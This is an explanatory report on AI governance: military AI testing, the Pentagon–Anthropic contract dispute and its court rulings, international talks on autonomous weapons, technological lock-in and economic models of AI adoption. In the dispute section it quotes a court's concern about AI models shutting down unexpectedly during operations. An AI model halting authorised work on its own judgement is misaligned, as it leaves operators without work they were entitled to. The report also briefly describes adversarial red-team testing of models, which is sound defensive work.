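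The proposal would also change when models are tested. Vendors would have to put their models through benchmarks before the Pentagon awards a contract, while a poor result can still lose them the sale. A unit within the Pentagon's AI office would attack the models as an enemy might, using classified knowledge that vendors lack. Testing would continue after deployment, because performance can decline as conditions move away from the training data. Nobody has established how often to repeat the tests, and the memo leaves this for the Pentagon to study. The proposal would add $10 million to the existing $10 million budget, a small sum compared with the $500 million that the regional and functional commands have for AI.

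Tests of the model alone would also miss how people work with it. The memo distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who must approve or adjust a decision before the system acts, from a human *on* the loop, who supervises a system that acts by itself and can step in. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expert test pilots could override an AI that flew air combat. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, whereas most worries about human oversight concern people who trust a machine too much. A rule requiring a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee better decisions unless someone has tested the human and the machine together.

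### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms of use for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to the court's opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".

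Both sides based their arguments partly on reliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could endanger operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Testers could measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong target and how often a model stops working mid-operation, but the dispute was ultimately about who had the authority to decide.

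The courts have so far given two answers. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of Hegseth's two designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explained the ruling as faulting the government for using powers outside the disputed contract to punish a refusal.

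Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Together they appear to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply, and to let contractors keep using it for unrelated work. This may change, because Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

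Neither ruling lets a supplier impose its safety conditions on the Pentagon. A supplier can refuse to sell, though Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, and the Pentagon can then look for a competitor that accepts "any lawful use". Hospitals buy medical devices that a separate body, the FDA, authorises, but the Pentagon buys military AI, uses it and runs most of the tests itself. Once its contracts permit every lawful use, limits on how it uses AI have to come from legislation and its own policies.

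The dispute may also make such conditions harder to see. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Department. Much of what the public knows about Claude's role in defence systems came out because one contractor publicised its disagreement.

One democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but have no say in who runs an AI company, so it is strange for a company's terms of service to determine how a country fights. One of the sharpest criticisms of military AI rests on a similar principle, that the people who build a technology should not decide how much danger the public must accept.

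### Lowered thresholds or lost time

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism". They mean replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vague alternatives that speed up military adoption and lower the standard of safety.

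The argument starts from risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act and below which a society may accept the danger. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop risk thresholds for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. Engineers can use such a limit to calculate whether a design is safe enough, and the public can debate whether the limit is right.

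Starr held that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk, and elected representatives, regulators and experts should decide together how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West say that nobody has held this discussion for AI, and that AI developers have instead set their own risk tolerances, which they justify by an arms race with China and by speculation about existential risk. Developers still use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", but Khlaaf and West argue that they now use them for practices that don't show that a system meets any accepted threshold. A safety case is traditionally a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so a developer cannot write one for a model without specifying what the model is for.

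The Pentagon already has a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, under which engineers must eliminate hazards where possible, minimise the rest and judge them against defined levels of acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West want large AI models to meet the same kind of test as any other defence system, and believe that many would fail. They also reject average human performance as the yardstick because AI errors differ unpredictably from human ones. They argue that fielding models that fail the Pentagon's test would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit and could deprive the United States of the advantage it is seeking.

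The history supports them on one important point, that rivalry does not by itself force a country to abandon demanding safety thresholds. American engineers worked out such thresholds during a nuclear arms race. But Starr's limit was for power stations in peacetime. When an army delays an air-defence system, its soldiers may die from attacks that the system would have stopped, and a sensible threshold has to count those deaths too. For the same reason, it seems too strict to rule out comparisons with human performance altogether. A commander choosing between an AI system and an exhausted crew needs to know how often each one fails and whether the AI's rarer failures are much worse.

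The Anthropic dispute does not fit their account well. They blamed technologists for lowering standards, but in 2026 a technology company said its product was too unreliable for a military use, and the government refused to accept a restriction on that use. By Starr's principle, Anthropic was right to report the danger but had no special right to decide what to do about it. Hegseth's directive was not the broad deliberation Starr had in mind either.

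American officials argue against delay mainly by pointing to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in June, as reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). A month earlier, he had called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and said that the government did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In its January strategy, the Pentagon applied the same reasoning to weapons and planning, judging that moving too slowly was the greater risk. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that China is rapidly bringing AI into its armed forces, but adds that the United States could expose weaknesses to its enemies if it accelerates without safeguards.

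Much of the disagreement depends on whether the systems work. If an AI planning tool helps a headquarters make better decisions, each extra month of testing delays a military advantage, but if it makes confident mistakes under attack, the side that fields it first is worse off. Officials' statements about the race do not settle this, because they are mostly about who has the best models and chips, and a country can lead in both while taking time to test its weapons. In November Bessent described China as "probably many years behind" in chips. If so, the United States has some time for testing, though a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in fielded systems.

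### International rules

Even a government that wanted to hold back on military AI would worry about a rival that did not. International rules could ease that worry. They are also a separate early opportunity, because two countries can agree on a limit before either has built the system it would cover.

The clearest agreement so far concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. Sullivan acknowledged that neither country was planning to give up that control, so the promise was easy to make. The agreement is a good example of acting early, but it has no means of checking compliance and does not mention AI in early-warning systems.

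Later talks were broader and less specific. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains nothing on human control of weapons. The incident channel could still be useful if, for example, a drone strayed across a border and one side needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it.

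President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This account rests on Bessent's remarks, and their wording varies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow an officer to launch a swarm of drones that then picks its own targets, while the first would seem to require a person for every target. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

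In the same week, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons fell short of what most participants wanted. The 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States was also reluctant to be bound, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

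The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate. Much will depend on how states define autonomous weapons. In 2022, according to CNAS, China wanted to ban only those that nobody can recall after launch and that kill indiscriminately. Such a ban would not cover a drone that chooses its own targets if its operators can recall it.

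Supporters of a treaty make almost the same argument for acting early as CNAS does. ABC News reported that they want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, and the weapons' limited use so far suggests there is still time. The convention's consensus rule will give Russia the same veto in 2028. Countries that want binding limits could negotiate outside the convention, as they did over landmines in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

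## Why a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads

CNAS and the campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons both assume that a technology becomes harder to change once it has spread. That is often true, but how much harder depends on which part of the technology needs changing.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge of Aston University set out the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought societies seldom manage both at once. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those harms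 were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge also proposed a response to the dilemma, which most people who cite it leave out. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out that most governments try to predict harms, whereas Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible. He advised choosing options that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. A hospital following this advice might turn down the most accurate dosing program in favour of one that logs every suggestion and that staff can switch off for an afternoon without cancelling appointments.

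Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several other remedies that later scholars neglected. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and to prefer low fixed costs when they do not know what a correction would cost. He also identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. Most AI software looks flexible by these signs, since a bank can start using a model within weeks and pay for it by the month, but the data centres that run the model show all four.

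Croy objected that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can judge early on how much to spend. A carmaker in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. But Croy also thought that people usually know something about a technology's consequences. Those of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. AI in high-risk domains is often closer to the electric car in this respect. Hospitals know what a wrong dose does and utilities know what happens when pumps stop, so they can estimate what a fallback is worth without predicting exactly how the AI will fail.

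### The economics of an early lead

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can win a market by getting ahead early. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, even if it is not the better side. Paying a few drivers to change would achieve nothing. A government can still move everyone together, as Sweden did on 3 September 1967, when all its traffic switched from the left to the right.

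Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. Each technology becomes more attractive with every adoption, because experience improves it. Economists call this increasing returns.

Suppose that A and B are dosing programs, and that a rural hospital values A at 6 and B at 10 before counting other users. Each hospital already using a program adds 0.5 to its value. The rural hospital will choose A once A's lead exceeds (10 − 6) / 0.5, or 8 hospitals. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general threshold as the buyer's natural preference for B divided by the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. Once A's lead passes this threshold, every later buyer chooses A, including those who would otherwise prefer B, so the lead can only grow.

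The table shows the rural hospital's choice when ten hospitals already use B. The numbers are invented.

| A's lead over B | Value of A | Value of B | Subsidy needed to make B equally attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 15 | None |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | None |
| 9 | 15.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| 50 | 36 | 15 | 21 |

A regulator who thinks B is safer could persuade the next rural hospital to choose it with a small subsidy just after the threshold, but would have to pay 42 times as much when the lead reaches 50. For this reason, ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change the outcome, as Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The example assumes that the fiftieth hospital adds as much value as the first. If the benefit levelled off, the required subsidy would too.

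Increasing returns also look weaker for AI models than for the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Many financial firms in the Cambridge survey used models from more than one supplier, which they would be unlikely to do if each needed to use the same model as everyone else.

Economists disagree about how often lock-in does harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, pointed out that a choice can be expensive to reverse and still be the best one available. It can also prove worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time. They counted lock-in as an avoidable error only if people passed up an option they knew was better and worth its cost, and they found little evidence that this happens. They disputed two popular examples, the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video format. David, the economist who had made the keyboard example famous,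 replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that dependence on past choices is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail.

This criticism doesn't refute the premise about cost, which is only that leaving a technology becomes more expensive. But the criticism weakens the case for having a regulator pick a design early. If nobody can yet tell which of two dosing programs is safer, the regulator may lock hospitals into the less safe one.

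### How an organisation comes to depend on AI

Lock-in can also develop inside a single organisation, whatever its competitors use. One cause is money already spent on connected equipment. For example, a water company might be choosing between two AI systems to run its pumps. System A costs $1 million a year to operate, and System B, which is safer, costs $800,000. Each needs its own sensors, which add $500,000 a year. A company that owns neither set of sensors would choose B, because the total is $1.3 million for B and $1.5 million for A. A company that has already paid for A's sensors would keep A, because it would spend only another $1 million on A but $1.3 million on B. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this perfectly rational, and it is for the company, but its customers might disagree if they suffer from A's failures.

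Dependence on a supplier is similar, except that much of the investment is in knowledge. A team that builds on one model writes instructions, tests and software connections to suit it, and has to recheck them all if it switches to another. Even the Pentagon, which was eager to stop using Claude, allowed months to remove it.

Staff may also lose the skills they need to work without the system. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% before the AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, a centre that stopped using AI would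 have been worse at finding adenomas than if it had never introduced AI.

Regulators' early decisions can set precedents that limit their later ones. Utah's experiment with prescription renewals began with one company and now includes several. If the state lets one company drop its doctors' review, it will struggle to require that review of a competitor with similar results. Precedent can also build up through ordinary procedures, as when the FDA clears a new device because it resembles an older one.

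Finally, as a technology spreads, more people have money and careers at stake in it. In August 2025, investors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. Collingridge was also concerned about experts. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s a scientist named Kehoe so dominated research on environmental lead that his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. AI has a similar weakness, because the companies that sell the largest models employ many of the people who best understand how to test them.

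Competition can narrow the options even without lobbying. Collingridge argued that rivals can become so sure of a technology's future that they compete only to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. The way American officials argue about China poses some of this risk, since they treat the country that adopts AI fastest as the likely winner.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is one of the best-known examples of lock-in. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Other designs slow the neutrons with graphite or with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) uses the industry's history to test the theory of increasing returns. Engineers considered light water inferior to other technologies, but it dominated the market, which Cowan attributed largely to its early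 adoption and heavy development.

The US Navy did much of that early work. It wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The first large American civilian plant opened two years later at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor that came out of the naval programme. It was not yet obvious that light-water reactors would win out. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain and France were both building them.

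In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the orders gave them experience that their rivals lacked. In 1969 France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and switched to light water. A compact design that suited submarines had become the standard for power stations on land, which have plenty of room. General-purpose AI models may be following a similar route, since their developers built them largely for conversation and programming, and utilities and hospitals are now adapting them.

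Nobody knows how good the rival designs would have become, because they received much less development, and Britain's later gas-cooled reactors ran badly over time and budget. The case is therefore good evidence that a lead is hard to reverse, but weaker evidence that an earlier decision would have been a better one.

Regulators could still make light-water reactors safer long after the design had become dominant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators ordered existing plants to change their control rooms, operator training and emergency procedures. These changes were expensive, but utilities did not have to replace their reactors.

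### Utilities and the internet

Utilities open valves and switch power lines with control systems made of software and small industrial computers. Engineers designed many of these systems for closed networks where every machine could be trusted. Modbus, a widely used method for sending commands, dates from 1979 and has no built-in way to check who sent them. Connecting such equipment to outside networks let staff monitor and operate it remotely, but CSET noted that it also gave attackers new ways in.

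Utilities could not fix this just by installing better software, because industrial controllers often stay in service for decades and updating one may mean stopping the process it runs. Instead, utilities have mostly protected the old equipment by separating control networks from office networks, restricting remote access and watching for unusual commands. Some of the insecure equipment is still in place.

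Regulation came late and unevenly. The United States approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid in 2008, more than a decade after utilities began going online, but water companies had no equivalent. When the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, three states and two industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months. By then, a federal rule faced organised opposition and had to protect thousands of water systems, many too small to employ a security specialist.

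Two attacks show why it matters that staff can work without a technology. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the water authority switched to manual operation. In both cases, the equipment could still be run by hand and staff still knew how to do it.

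This history supports Pendleton and colleagues' comparison with AI, but AI could make recovery harder. An operator who sends commands over the internet still has to know which commands to give. If an AI system makes those decisions, operators may get less practice, and a utility may employ fewer of them.

### Cryptography in a hurry

Computers worldwide are now going through an urgent change of this kind. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, so organisations had unknowingly been installing flawed protection. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from "several years out" to the first half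 of 2027.

They can move this fast because the replacement already exists. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers, and it published its first finished standards in 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies issued three days earlier, supported the US government's call for everyone to adopt the standards as soon as possible. Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available worked here, even though NIST was preparing for a different threat.

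The companies' deadline covers their own systems. Payment terminals, electricity meters and industrial controllers also contain cryptography. Some of it is in chips that can't be reprogrammed, so someone has to find and replace those devices one by one. Many devices use cryptography to check that a software update is genuine. If an attacker can make a fake update pass that check, the owner can no longer trust a remote update to fix the problem.

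### When late control worked

Cars were already widespread when the United States began to regulate their safety seriously. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, and from 1968 federal standards required seat belts in new cars. Deaths per mile driven fell by more than three-quarters over the next half-century, although better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed.

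A carmaker could add a seat belt without redesigning the engine, the roads or the fuel supply. The government had to regulate only a few manufacturers, and as drivers replaced their old cars, the new equipment spread without a recall. Deaths on the road were also easy to count. Other effects of the car, such as suburbs built without shops within walking distance, have been much harder to change because manufacturers can't fix them by replacing a part in next year's model.

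Organised interests still delayed some improvements. Federal officials first proposed requiring airbags or other automatic protection in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s, after years of industry resistance and a Supreme Court case.

Regulators acted faster in stock markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. Five weeks later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules that automatically paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved too sharply. Regulators later added price bands that block trades too far from the recent price.

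All the orders went to a small number of exchanges that could stop them, so the regulator did not have to understand or rewrite every trading program. The exchanges could also cancel many of the worst trades afterwards. The trading pauses had faults, and on one day in August 2015 they triggered more than a thousand times and made some investment funds harder to price. But they were much easier to introduce than a shared record of every order, which depended on hundreds of firms changing their own systems. The Commission required that record in 2012, and it took most of a decade to begin working.

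*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more severe for some issues than others, and these cases suggest some reasons. Late control worked where the harm was plain enough to justify it and a regulator could add a safeguard at a few points that everyone had to use. By this test, a limit on the payments a bank's AI agent can make would be fairly easy to impose late, since the payments go through systems the bank controls. It would be much harder to correct the influence of a diagnostic model on thousands of doctors, who may not notice that their judgement has changed.

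### What remote updates can fix

Arthur assumed that each buyer was stuck with the version it chose. This assumption fits reactors well but AI models poorly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer in a day, so regulators could demand a correction long after the model had spread. Regulators have less control over a model if anyone can freely download its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), because the developer cannot change copies on other people's computers.

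Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that AI makes the control dilemma worse because it develops quickly, works opaquely and spreads across sectors. Rapid development makes a hospital's tests of a model out of date sooner, but it also allows a faulty model to be replaced sooner. Opacity is the more serious problem because it makes mistakes harder to discover. For Collingridge, a decision is easy to correct only if people can both discover and repair a mistake quickly, and remote updates help only with the repair.

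Updates can also spread a fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew it after little more than an hour, but many machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand over the following days.

People's habits change more slowly than equipment. In 1984, sixteen years after seat belts became compulsory in new American cars, only about one driver in seven wore one. It took state laws, police enforcement and long publicity campaigns to bring use to about nine in ten. Similarly, a developer can correct a drug-dosing model overnight, but nurses who have stopped checking its arithmetic will take longer to start again.

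The premise that a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads is strongest for staffing, skills and connected equipment, and weakest for the model itself and for limits on what it may do. A hospital can protect itself without knowing how its AI will fail, for instance by running one shift a month without it and insisting on a contract it can leave. But the hospital then gives up some of the efficiency it bought the AI for, and to decide whether one shift a month is the right number, it needs some idea of how often it will have to work without the AI.

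## Acting early or waiting to learn

Whether a government should act before the harms of AI are known depends largely on which of two kinds of learning it can count on. Learning by testing means finding out about harms through time, research and trials, without deployment. For example, a hospital can test its AI before installation to estimate how often it will fail. Learning by use means finding out from real deployment, as when the hospital installs the AI and counts the failures.

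People in this debate use "waiting" to describe opposite policies. Egan and colleagues used "wait-and-see" to criticise governments that put off regulation while companies go ahead. Economists usually mean delaying the technology itself. A government that restricts medical AI early, rather than waiting, makes hospitals wait to adopt it. The economic models below are about how fast a society should adopt a technology, so they bear on early regulation when it slows adoption.

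### Confidence that grows with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it causes damage, though the amount varies by sector, and some sectors cannot return to the old technology.

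Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it could strike in any year, so each year without one makes it a little more likely that none will ever happen. In one numerical example, the estimated probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20% and falls to 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

A sector should adopt the new technology once its potential damage, δ, is below a threshold, L:

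L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [ (α − r) / (μλη) − r / (ρ − gₒ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| α | Output from each unit of the new technology's quality | 1 |
| r | The old technology's quality divided by the new one's | 1 at first, then falling |
| μ | Current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming | 20% at first |
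| λ | Yearly rate at which a coming disaster strikes | 5%, an average wait of 20 years |
| η | Probability that a sector using the new technology cannot go back | 50% |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which people discount the future | 4% |
| gₙ | Yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 2.6% or 3.8% |
| gₒ | Yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 2% |

The term (α − r) is what a sector gains each year by switching. Dividing it by μλη, the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, gives the gain per unit of risk. The last term subtracts the old technology's output, which a trapped sector loses permanently. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so L rises and sectors that are more dangerous can adopt it.

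With these values, the formula gives the following best shares of sectors using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Share adopting, 2.6% growth | Share adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

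Adoption is gradual because a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others. A sector where the damage would be modest can adopt AI while a disaster is still fairly likely, but the most dangerous sector should wait until one looks very unlikely.

Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. One reason is that misuse does more damage as the technology becomes more capable. The other is that faster growth raises the present value of future losses. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1 / (ρ − gₙ), where ρ is the discount rate and gₙ is the technology's growth rate. That is about 71 when the technology grows at 2.6%, but 500 when it grows at 3.8%, so a trapped sector has far more to lose. The gains are also larger, but most of them lie far in the future, and a few years'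 delay gives up only a small part of them. If a disaster would do less damage than the new technology's output is worth, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

The 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts. The example assumes that even the safest sector would lose the value of its entire output in a disaster, and that the new technology starts out no better than the old. If the technology started out twice as good and growth were at the lower rate, about a quarter of sectors should adopt immediately under the formula. The order in which sectors should adopt is the result that carries over to real policy.

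### Why one rule for every sector falls short

Firms will not follow that order on their own. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each firm counts only the damage it would bear, which may be less than the damage to society. Their example is a social media platform that profits from AI-made disinformation while harming democracy. Suppose the platform could do damage of 4 and would bear 1 of it, while a hospital could do damage of 2 and would bear all of it. At the lower growth rate, the platform would adopt after about 18 years and the hospital after about 29. The best time for society would be after about 40 years for the platform and about 29 for the hospital.

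A uniform tax on AI would delay both, but the platform would still adopt AI first, because the tax doesn't change which of them bears more of its own damage. A separate tax for each sector could fix this if it equalled the expected damage that the sector's firms impose on others. The government could also let the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and bar the rest until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial. They proved that some version of it always improves on leaving firms alone. A uniform tax is enough only if the sectors that threaten society most are also the ones whose own firms would suffer most.

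This supports separate rules for banks, hospitals and power companies, provided regulators have a rough idea of how much damage a failure in each sector could do. They often do, because the damage from a failed pump or payment system depends mostly on what the pump or system does.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes that society cannot make the technology safer or stop people misusing it, though Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if society can do either. It also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, whereas most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the gamble. The most criticised assumption is that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defended it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before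 a technology is widespread. But if no bank lets AI trade, twenty years without an AI trading crash are poor evidence about what would happen if banks did.

### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) built a simpler model to show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose hospitals could use an AI system for two years. If they all use it, the benefit, b, is 1 each year. The probability, μ, that the system is harmful is 0.3, in which case it also does damage, d, of 4 each year. The discount factor, β, is 0.9, so a gain next year is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now. A share x of hospitals use the system in the first year. If the system is harmful, x is also the probability that people find out by the end of that year.

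When hospitals can stop using the system, the value of the whole plan is:

V = x(b − μd) + β × max{0, (1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d}

The first part is the expected result of the first year, and the second is the expected result of the following year. In the second year, hospitals drop the system if it has proved harmful. Otherwise, they all adopt it, unless the remaining risk outweighs the expected benefit.

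If every hospital adopts at once, x is 1. The expected value of the first year is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, but by the end of that year everyone knows whether the system is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and worth 1 in the second year, which adds 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, for a total of 0.43. Accepting an expected loss in the first year makes sense because hospitals can act on what they learn.

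If hospitals cannot stop using the system, those that adopted a harmful one in the first year lose another 3 in the second. This subtracts βμx²(d − b) from the value. If the remaining hospitals adopt when no harm has appeared, the total is −0.18 + 0.61x − 0.81x², which peaks at about −0.065 when 38% of hospitals adopt in the first year. Keeping the share fixed in both years also loses 0.38x, so the best choice is not to adopt at all.

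Now suppose a test without deployment would detect a harmful system half the time. Hospitals wait a year and adopt the system only if the test finds nothing. The system has a 70% chance of being safe and a 15% chance of being harmful but passing the test. The second year is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × (1 − 4), or 0.25, which is 0.225 after discounting.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Every hospital adopts now and can stop later | 0.43 |
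| Hospitals wait, then adopt if the test finds nothing | 0.225 |
| Nobody adopts | 0 |
| Every hospital adopts now and cannot stop | −0.38 |

The ranking depends equally on how many harmful systems the test catches and how likely hospitals are to be unable to stop using AI, both of which a regulator could try to estimate. If the test caught about 75% of harmful systems, waiting would be as good as reversible adoption. If hospitals adopt everywhere and there is a probability η that they cannot stop, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the plan is worth 0.43 − 0.81η. Waiting for the imperfect test is better once η passes about 25%.

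With these benefits and damages, reversible adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below about 39%, and some irreversible adoption is worthwhile if it is below about 29%. (The formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61% and 33%, but they do not follow from the draft's own objective functions.) At 28%, just below the 29% threshold, it would be best for about 42% of hospitals to adopt a system they could never remove.

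Learning by use sometimes favours a gradual rollout. Suppose the probability of harm is 20% and adoption is irreversible. Adopting the system in every hospital would be worth 0.38, but starting with 69% of hospitals would be worth about 0.43, because the others could still avoid it if it proved harmful. Gans found more generally that the chance to learn from irreversible use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and may persuade a pessimistic one to try the technology.

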